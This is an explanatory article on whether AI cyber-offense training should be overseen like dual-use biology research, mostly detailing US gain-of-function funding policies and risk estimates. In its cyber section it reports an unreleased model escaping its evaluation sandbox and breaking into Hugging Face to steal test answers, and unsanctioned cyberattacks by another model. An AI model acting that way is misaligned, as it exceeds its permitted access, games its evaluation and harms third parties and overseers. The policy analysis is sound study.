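# Should training for offensive cyber capability be governed like dual-use research?

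## What is dual-use research of concern, and why compare hacking models to it?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-sciences research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The United States has had special rules for it since 2012. Funding agencies and research institutions review certain experiments for risk, and at times the government has paused or barred federal money for a class of them. AI companies now train and test models that can find software flaws and use them to break into computers. In 2026, people including a virologist, three computer scientists and a former New York politician compared this work to dangerous biology research and called for more outside control of it.

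"Dual use" is a broad term. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, applies it to any research that people could use for good or bad ends. That includes much of microbiology, since knowing how a germ causes disease helps both those who want to treat it and those who want to spread it. "Dual-use research of concern" is a much smaller category. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research open to misuse, defined it in 2007 as research that one can reasonably anticipate will produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board wanted to emphasize that only a small set of experiments should raise significant issues. The definition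 depends on what a researcher can expect from the work, not on what the researcher hopes to achieve, and this distinction matters a good deal when applying it to AI.

### The ferret experiments

Most of the later rules came out of a case that began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, spoke at a conference in Malta. He announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. A second team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, got the same general result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the flu strain behind the 2009 pandemic. The US government funded the work.

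Wild H5N1 was devastating bird populations at the time. It seldom infected people, probably only through direct contact with infected birds, and it did not spread from person to person. But people who caught it often died. *Dual-use decision making* gives a case-fatality rate of 59 percent. That rate is based on known cases, so it may be too high if mild infections go unnoticed. Public health officials worried that the virus might mutate to spread easily among humans while staying just as lethal.

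The two teams wanted to know whether that could happen. Kawaoka's paper, *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012), examined which changes would let a virus of this type spread among mammals, and both teams found that a few were enough. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that each change in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though never all in one strain, so the wild virus might have been partway to spreading among mammals. Supporters of the research said it alerted the world to a real pandemic threat and could help develop treatments.

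The experiments did not show that the altered viruses would spread among people. Some early reports also overstated how deadly the viruses were. No ferret that caught Fouchier's strain through the air died, but *A Plea for Caution* described the strain as highly efficient at killing the infected animals.

Fouchier himself called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. People feared that someone might use the papers to make the virus on purpose, which is why the NSABB at first wanted the journals to leave out key details. They also feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory by accident. Specialists call protection against deliberate misuse biosecurity and protection against accidents biosafety, and the National Academies found that the main worry about this kind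 of research shifted over the years from biosecurity to biosafety. The affair also revealed that the United States had no general policy for research that creates or strengthens pathogens able to cause a pandemic, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

The ferret studies are the standard example of gain-of-function research, a phrase with a broad sense and a narrow one. Broadly, it means any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as engineering a bacterium to make insulin. Narrowly, it means work that makes pathogens more dangerous, and the political dispute is only about that work. Epstein blames the ambiguity for complicating US policy and public debate for the next decade. The phrase is even more ambiguous when applied to AI, because the purpose of training a model is to give it new abilities.

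### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider could abuse, and an exploit is a working way to abuse it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, and researchers measure that step separately. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a test that gives a model a reported vulnerability and checks whether the model can turn it into a real exploit. Its 898 tasks come from flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A patch is the repair that closes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists, which is why attackers prize it.

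Breaking into computer systems is also an ordinary part of defending them. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find, and those testers use much the same techniques as criminals.

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over a network. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published, and can't take them back once people have downloaded them. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a model from other systems and the internet during testing.

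### Three activities that the debate tends to merge

When people speak of labs "building hacking AI", they may mean any of three things.

Cyber training here means training a model to make it better at hacking. The biological activity it most resembles is the ferret experiments. In both, people choose a dangerous property, set out to strengthen it, and end up with something more dangerous than they started with. The motive for cyber training can be just as respectable, since a model that finds flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them.

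Hacking ability can also be a by-product of general training in coding and reasoning. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as a specialist in long coding tasks and work done with little supervision. According to the paper, it had no specific training for cybersecurity, yet it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of zero-days. The closest parallel in biology is an experiment with an ordinary purpose that happens to produce a more dangerous microbe. But that result would usually surprise a biologist, whereas an AI lab now has every reason to expect hacking ability, because a model that is good at writing and repairing code has learned a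 great deal about how code breaks. The DURC definition is based on what can be expected, so a lab could not exempt its general training from a rule with that wording merely by saying that it had never aimed at hacking.

Outsiders can't always easily tell whether training added hacking skill to a model or mostly removed refusals from a model that already had the skill. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI also withheld from the general public. The name suggests a security purpose, but outsiders can't tell from it which kind of training OpenAI did.

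Labs and outside institutes also run capability evaluations, which try to find out the most that a model can do. They often switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI was running a test like this in July 2026 when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. The biological counterpart is work on a dangerous microbe that the laboratory already has and does not intend to strengthen, where the hazard is escape. In 2014 US government laboratories admitted to shipping live anthrax that they should have inactivated first, and to finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Epstein points out that these lapses did not involve modifying or constructing a potential pandemic pathogen, so a rule about creating dangerous pathogens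 would not have prevented them. Similarly, a rule that covered only cyber training would not have addressed the poor isolation of OpenAI's test.

### Who makes the comparison, and what they want

People who worry about AI in general have discussed the idea, as have those who worry about hacking. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, considers researchers who build parts of a dangerous capability to learn how to detect it, and concludes that this looks like gain-of-function research. The reasoning resembles that of the ferret studies, in which scientists made the threat so that they could recognise it.

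The incidents of summer 2026 brought the comparison into political debate. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council who now works at the consultancy Chartwell Strategy Group, made it on 30 August in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). Borelli believes that the US government allowed and funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards, and that AI developers are pushing their technology with as little restraint. He writes that AI has already had its own "lab leaks", citing the Hugging Face break-in and unsanctioned cyberattacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

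In July the government had barred federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Borelli rejects that "extreme approach" for AI and does not want to stop American companies from building it. Borelli instead wants mandatory reporting of adverse incidents, so that the public no longer depends on the companies' goodwill. Borelli also asks the president to extend an executive order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. In the longer term, Borelli wants a way to pace development, with "speed limits" and brakes, and early steps toward an agreement with China, because pacing at home would be futile without one.

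Borelli weakens the argument by treating the COVID-19 pandemic as the product of gain-of-function research, when the pandemic's origin is still disputed. The proposals don't depend on that claim, though. Little in them comes from the DURC system, which centers on reviewing an experiment before it starts, whereas an incident report comes afterwards. The request about internal systems is closer to biological practice, where the rules apply to work inside the laboratory whether or not anything is meant to leave it.

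In a letter, 15 AI safety and policy groups called the Hugging Face break-in a "clear warning shot" and demanded a federal investigation. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported the letter and the AI incidents in the same August issue as the new ban on gain-of-function funding.

Virologists have worked under these rules for years, and one who studies emerging viruses, Angela Rasmussen, published a satire in October about the lack of similar rules for AI. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) recasts the year's AI incidents as virus leaks from "Lab 1" and "Lab 2", while an imagined member of the public grows more and more insistent that somebody should step in. Rasmussen objects that virologists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules while AI companies regulate themselves. That difference is real,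 but the satire treats a model that reaches another company's server as if it were a virus infecting a host, and whether the two are comparable is one of the things in dispute.

Happe and colleagues come closest to borrowing DURC itself. They suggest oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle microbes, and review boards with a specific mandate to judge the proliferation risk of a new security model before anyone publishes it. If a research model could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, they would have its makers test it only in isolation and not release it openly. They also give a reason to doubt that this approach will transfer smoothly from biology. The cost of setting up a biological laboratory keeps out many would-be abusers, whereas using or spreading an off-the-shelf model costs very little. This strengthens the case for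 acting early, at the lab developing the model, because control after release is less likely to work.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that defenders can use AI's ability to find vulnerabilities to patch software at scale almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in. Nobody can protect a whole population against a new flu that readily. Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, so a strict review of one company's training might guard a capability that others already have. The same post still argues that decisions about releasing such models are not one company's responsibility alone. It predicts eventual regulation and calls for more transparency and information sharing in the meantime.

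Not everyone in biology welcomes the exchange of ideas, either. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) likens the AI warnings to the old gain-of-function debate and asks whether they are overblown. The virologist Kristian Andersen, one of the sceptics in the essay, objects that a company like Anthropic can now decide for itself which biological research is too dangerous and shut it down. His complaint concerns biologists who use AI, but it is relevant to hacking models because there, too, the company often decides what is too dangerous.

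### The question in its parts

Rules for cyber training modeled on those for DURC would need a way to identify the training runs they cover, including those where hacking ability is only a by-product. The 2012 DURC policy defined its scope with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, and a rule for AI would need some equivalent. Somebody would also have to review the training runs and be able to enforce the decisions. US biology policy relies mainly on the power to withhold federal research money, which gives the government little leverage over a company that pays for its own training.

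Reviewers would then have to weigh the risks and benefits of a skill that both attackers and defenders use. They would need to know whether a sandbox can contain a capable model as reliably as a high-containment laboratory contains a virus, and what happens when the sandbox fails. The remaining part is publication. The sensitive material in the ferret dispute described a method that a reader would still have needed a laboratory to carry out, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights releases the working model.

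## How does the United States review dangerous biology?

Most US rules on dangerous biology are conditions of federal research grants, so a company that pays for its own experiments can usually disregard them. The main exception is the select agent program, which is based on 2002 statutes and covers anyone who keeps certain germs and toxins, regardless of who pays for the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes the rules as "a patchwork of regulations and guidance."

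The government has issued five sets of funding conditions since 2012. In the table, HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research.

| Rules | What brings a project under them | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, combined with one of seven listed effects | A committee at the institution, then the funding agency | Work under a risk mitigation plan, or no funding |
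| P3CO, 2017 | An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, on advice from an HHS panel | Funding, funding with conditions, or none |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents (Category 1) or an enhanced pandemic pathogen (Category 2) | Institution and agency, plus the agency's parent department for Category 2 | Funding, funding with conditions, or none |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent, combined with one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | The funding agency, on advice from a single federal review body | A funding ban for DGOF research; review for potential DGOF research |
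| Select agent rules | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent or toxin | Federal health or agriculture officials | Registration and inspection; fines or prison for violations |

A proposal to repeat Fouchier's ferret experiment is a convenient test case because its outcome would have depended on which row of this table applied.

### The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to search the research they funded or conducted for DURC. The 2014 policy set duties for universities and other institutions that received federal money for life sciences. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guide from the federal Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), explains that institutions have these duties because they know the work in their own laboratories best and so are in the best position to promote responsible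 conduct.

A project had to meet three conditions to count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, which included the Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the smallpox viruses and highly pathogenic bird flu. It had to be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Reviewers then had to decide whether it met the definition of DURC. The first two conditions required little more than checking lists, but the third required reviewers to predict what strangers might do with the results.

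Under the 2014 policy, a researcher who worked with a listed agent had to refer the project to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people. If the committee decided that the project was dual-use research of concern (DURC), the institution had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to send it a draft risk mitigation plan. The plan might change the design of the experiment, add security measures or settle in advance how the researchers would communicate their findings. The agency had to approve the plan, and the committee had to review it at least once a year. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research.

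An agency could refuse to fund a project, but neither policy required agencies to refuse any particular kind of experiment. The ferret experiment would have met all three criteria for review, since it made a listed virus more transmissible. The institution would have written a plan, and the work could have gone ahead with the agency's approval.

Experiments on unlisted pathogens fell outside federal oversight. ASPR's guide acknowledges that such research may also be DURC and allows institutions to review it, but federal agencies took no part in any such review.

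### P3CO and its eight criteria

P3CO ended a pause, begun in 2014, on funding for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued general guidance in January 2017, and HHS published its own framework that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only agency to develop a review process under the guidance and the only one to report funding any such work.

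The DURC policies started from a list of agents, whereas P3CO started from a description of the pathogen that an experiment would create, transfer or use. The 2017 documents define a potential pandemic pathogen as one that probably spreads easily enough to get out of control among people and probably causes serious illness or death in many of those it infects. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence, so a wild virus does not count, however dangerous it is.

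Review came late in the funding process. A proposal first had to pass the ordinary scientific review for grants. If the funding agency then wanted to support it and thought that it might involve an enhanced pathogen of this kind, the agency referred it to a panel at HHS with expertise in several fields. The panel advised the agency, which made the final decision. The HHS framework set eight criteria, and a project had to satisfy all of them:

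1. Independent experts have reviewed the research and found it scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well at lower risk.
5. The researcher and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and that they can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
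6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly, so that society can benefit from them.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion makes a credible pandemic threat a condition of approval because the research is justified by preparing for something nature might produce. Creating an enhanced virus that nature would never produce adds a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural outbreak.

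The framework attached no numbers to these tests. The third criterion, for example, did not specify how large a benefit would justify a given chance of a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt anyone can answer this reliably, because data are scarce and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Others reply that regulators in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

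Under these rules, the ferret experiment would have gone to the HHS panel. The panel's recommendation would have depended heavily on the fourth criterion, because critics of such work argue that safer methods can answer the same questions. Defenders reply that only this type of experiment can prove that a wild virus can acquire pandemic potential. A panel persuaded by the defenders could have recommended funding.

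### The 2024 policy and the order that overtook it

In May 2024 OSTP merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 broadened DURC to include every agent and toxin on the select agent list, and required both the institution and the funding agency to oversee the research. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and types of experiment that need review and would place substantial new burdens on institutions.

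Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. These are pathogens that an experiment has made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, and that are likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. The definition applied to a pathogen "regardless of its progenitor agent," so a project could fall into Category 2 even if it started from a fairly harmless virus. Category 2 proposals needed a further review by the funding agency's parent department (HHS, for an NIH grant).

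The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

The order also stopped work in the meantime. It introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and listed seven outcomes. NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 gives the last as "generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin." A second *Implementation Update* put the order into practice that June. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition, at least until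 the new policy was in place.

A Chinese-language article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half of them concern tuberculosis.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal support for that research.

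A project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the protection that a vaccine gives against it;
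3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it to evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or which tissues the agent can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences." The policy defines these as substantial harm to an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One of its examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Information can also count as a source of such harm.

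The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The bigger change is that the new policy drops the list of 15 agents. A biological agent can now be any microorganism or toxin, or a component of one, that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing or damage food, water, equipment or natural resources. The new policy describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

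Without a list, reviewers must rely far more on the condition about consequences. Suppose a microbiologist wants to breed a drug-resistant strain of a common bacterium to learn how resistance arises. The project is clearly meant to produce the third outcome, so its eligibility for federal money depends on whether the strain could seriously harm society. Under the DURC policies, a reviewer could have quickly excluded the project because the bacterium was not on the list.

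Research meets the definition's condition about outcomes if it is intended to produce one of them, even if the experiment fails. It also meets the condition if it "achieves" such an outcome unintentionally or poses a substantial risk of doing so.

Research that falls short of this standard may still be "potential DGOF research," which the government can fund after a review. This category covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society. A project has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome from it "with a non-trivial likelihood." They can disregard results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy therefore bans work with a substantial risk and requires a review of work with a non-trivial one, but it gives no figure for either, so much will depend on how agencies and reviewers draw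 the line.

The review also has a different purpose from P3CO's. The HHS panel could conclude that creating a dangerous virus was worth the risk. The new reviewers must ensure that the project will not become DGOF research, and the risk mitigation plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to prevent that. A repeat of the ferret experiment would probably never reach them, because trying to make a virus that could cause a pandemic more transmissible is DGOF research from the start.

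A footnote to the definition of DGOF research complicates the ban. According to the footnote, some research will help to produce medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and this benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm to society. A researcher could therefore argue that a project with a large enough medical benefit does not meet the definition. But the policy's opening paragraph describes research of this kind as something nobody should undertake "in any circumstance." The two passages are hard to reconcile, and agencies will have to decide how much the footnote permits.

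A separate part of the policy bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern, whatever the experiment. Before funding research in other countries, an agency must check that the institution meets US standards of biosafety and biosecurity.

### From attestation to award

The procedure begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the work is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to that decision in writing. If the work might fall into either category, the investigator and the institutional review entity do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the application goes in.

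The review entity is the same kind of committee the 2014 policy relied on. It must have at least five members with enough life sciences expertise to judge the research and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community. Each institution must also appoint an official contact for DGOF research, who certifies that its applications are accurate and truthful.

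The funding agency then reads the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for risky work that the investigator did not identify. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, the investigator and the committee must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The agency sends these to a new national panel, the independent third-party review body.

A single review body is to serve all federal funding agencies. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. It should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable." Agency heads can ask it to complete a review within 30 days if the work's potential benefits exceed its potential risks and the work either responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national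 security.

The review body is not fully independent, since the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on grants. The policy permits potential DGOF research "following review and recommendation" by the body, but doesn't make clear whether an agency could fund a project the body had advised against. A stronger bill, the Risky Research Review Act, was introduced in the Senate in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would create a board in the executive branch whose vote would determine whether an agency could fund a high-risk project.

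Once a project is funded, the local committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the risk turns out to be greater than expected, investigators must stop the work and report it.

### Audits and penalties

The system depends heavily on what investigators report about their own work. Most will presumably submit a negative attestation, a statement that the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, and their projects will normally get no further review. The funding agency can challenge an attestation, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, so a body that audited 1 percent would still comply.

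An investigator or institution that violates the policy may immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The same penalties can follow a negative attestation that is deliberately false, or a failure to recognize and report dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research that arises unexpectedly. The government may also attribute one researcher's violation to the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor their staff.

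The policy also strengthens the threat of a suit under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to sue people who defraud it. A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's losses, but these suits often fail because the defendant shows that the broken promise would not have affected payment. To make that defense harder, the policy requires grant agreements to include a confirmation that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions under the act.

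### Is the new system running?

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, gives agencies 90 days from the policy's release (until 18 October 2026) to establish the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to publish guidance on carrying out the policy. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. In early September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the agency's specific requirements as forthcoming.

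The policy's deadline for guidance is ambiguous. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, while another gives agency heads 180 days, which would run until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their own departments. Institutions have the same 180 days to set up review committees and appoint contacts for DGOF research. The Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan, which could add to the delay.

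These dates matter most to researchers whose projects NIH flagged in 2025. Under the NIH notice, those projects, including any that would pass the new review, stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Agencies need both to sort the projects into research they must stop funding and research the body can review.

### How far the funding rules reach

The 2026 policy binds investigators who receive or apply for federal life sciences money, institutions that receive it and the agencies that provide it. These institutions must evaluate all of their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work that a company or charity pays for, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research to their main federal funder each year. The policy "strongly encourages" them to develop ways of stopping DGOF research, but the ban applies only to federal money,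 so a university could continue a privately funded DGOF experiment without violating the ban.

NIH has used grants in a similar way for decades. Its guidelines on research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material require local biosafety committees to review certain experiments. The guidelines cover a whole institution if NIH supports any such research there. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace them.

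A company that takes no federal money has no duties under the 2026 policy. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal grants and contracts. That warning could matter to a company that hopes to sell to the government, but other companies can ignore it.

The government acknowledges this gap in the policy's first footnote, writing that stopping all DGOF research in the United States will take "additional statutory action," which means Congress would have to pass a law. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that Executive Order 14292 called for a strategy on research without federal funding. In the footnote, the government leaves the matter to a working group that will explore regulatory and legislative options.

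The gap is large, since a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service also warns that a ban on federal funding could push scientists toward private institutions or countries with fewer restrictions. Either move would make the experiments harder for the federal government to monitor without making them safer.

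### The select agent rules

The 2026 policy does not change the select agent rules. Congress created the current program in 2002, after the 2001 anthrax letters, with one statute on threats to human health and another on threats to animals and plants. HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep the lists of agents and toxins and must review them at least every two years.

A laboratory that wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register with the program. The people who will have access to the agent must also register, after a federal background check. The laboratory also needs biosafety, security and incident response plans. In 2023 the program had 226 registered organizations and 8,599 registered individuals. Because possession triggers these requirements, they apply to a pharmaceutical company in the same way as to a university with an NIH grant.

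The HHS inspector general can investigate violations of the select agent rules and impose fines, which the statute set at up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustments for inflation. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. By contrast, someone who never wanted a federal grant has almost nothing to lose by violating the funding policies.

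The program has wider legal reach than the DURC and DGOF policies, but it controls a narrower set of things. Its officials mostly check whether a laboratory can hold a dangerous agent safely and whether its staff can be trusted, and do not usually consider whether an experiment is worth doing. A few experiments need approval in advance, such as giving a listed agent resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control the disease it causes.

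The program also covers only what is on its lists. The H5N1 virus in the ferret experiment is a select agent, so a private company would have to register to repeat the work. Seasonal flu is not listed. If the same company used its own money to make a seasonal strain deadlier, it would not need to register to keep the starting virus, and the 2026 policy would only encourage it to have someone review the experiment.

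## What did the gain-of-function dispute show about such reviews?

The US government has twice stopped funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous while it worked out how to review such research, first from October 2014 to December 2017 and again starting in May 2025. Between the two stops, the P3CO review examined four proposals. Scientists publicly disagreed about how likely such research was to start a pandemic, and the two best-known estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

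### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of the two ferret studies, voluntarily agreed to suspend such work on H5N1 for 60 days. They later extended the suspension to about a year.

The government intervened after a series of accidents in 2014 at its own laboratories, which belonged to NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Besides the anthrax and smallpox lapses, staff contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with deadly H5N1. Epstein remarks that these laboratories should have had the most thorough safety procedures of any. The same mistakes could happen with an engineered virus.

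In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks" and benefits. In its statement, quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, the group called any laboratory infection worrying, but considered infection with a new, highly transmissible strain much more serious. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included both leaders of the ferret studies, replied that the work was essential and that scientists could do it safely. It added that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because the results of such research are so often unexpected. If that is true, requiring such an analysis will either block experiments or become a formality.

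On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited the recent accidents as background. The White House also asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop such work voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

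NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. At least one letter seems to have stopped work that the pause was not meant to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told the NSABB that her order to stop work extended to surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, KBIA (2014) reported.

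Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later put the number of paused projects at 21. He told reporters that ten of them eventually got exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that eight of the remaining 11 were on flu and three were on MERS.

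The pause was supposed to last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy. That took two National Academies symposia, a risk-benefit study, a report from the NSABB and White House guidance. HHS issued its P3CO framework on 19 December 2017, 38 months after the pause began. Two of the frozen projects went through the new review in 2018, and HHS approved both with changes. Nine others received neither an exemption nor a P3CO review. The pause remained in force for federal departments that never set up their own review.

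Collins did not consider the new policy "a particularly significant change", since NIH had kept assessing and funding some of this research throughout.

### How Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an example of the calculation they thought it should produce. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby is a specialist in health security. They treated risk as probability times consequence and worked out both for research on an airborne form of bird flu:

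1. **The chance of a laboratory infection.** Laboratories in the select agent program had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
2. **The chance that the infection spreads widely.** One simulation put this at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the wider range by 0.2 percent gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.
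3. **The number of deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, the toll would be between about 17 million and 1.6 billion.

The paper gives the last range as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because it doesn't follow from the inputs or fit the final result of an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

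The expected toll is an average, and in nearly every year the real toll would be zero. By the same estimate, ten such laboratories working for ten years would together have roughly a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated the infection rate from the records of NIAID's own laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. They called all their estimates illustrative and gave reasons they might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work often have better containment than the standard level 3, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate calculated from them look lower than it was.

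### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

Fouchier responded in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He kept the method but changed the inputs to fit his own laboratory in Rotterdam.

He started with the total time that people had access to select agents over the period, which was 70,000 person-years. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of a viral infection at less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He cut this by a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and a rule that people handle animals in pairs. He acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of these precautions and that the factor was an assumption. He then cut the remaining risk by 65 percent because his staff were vaccinated against the virus, and what was left by 80 percent because anyone exposed would get an antiviral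 drug. This gave a risk of about 1 in 10 million per person per year, or about one infection in a million years for a laboratory of ten people.

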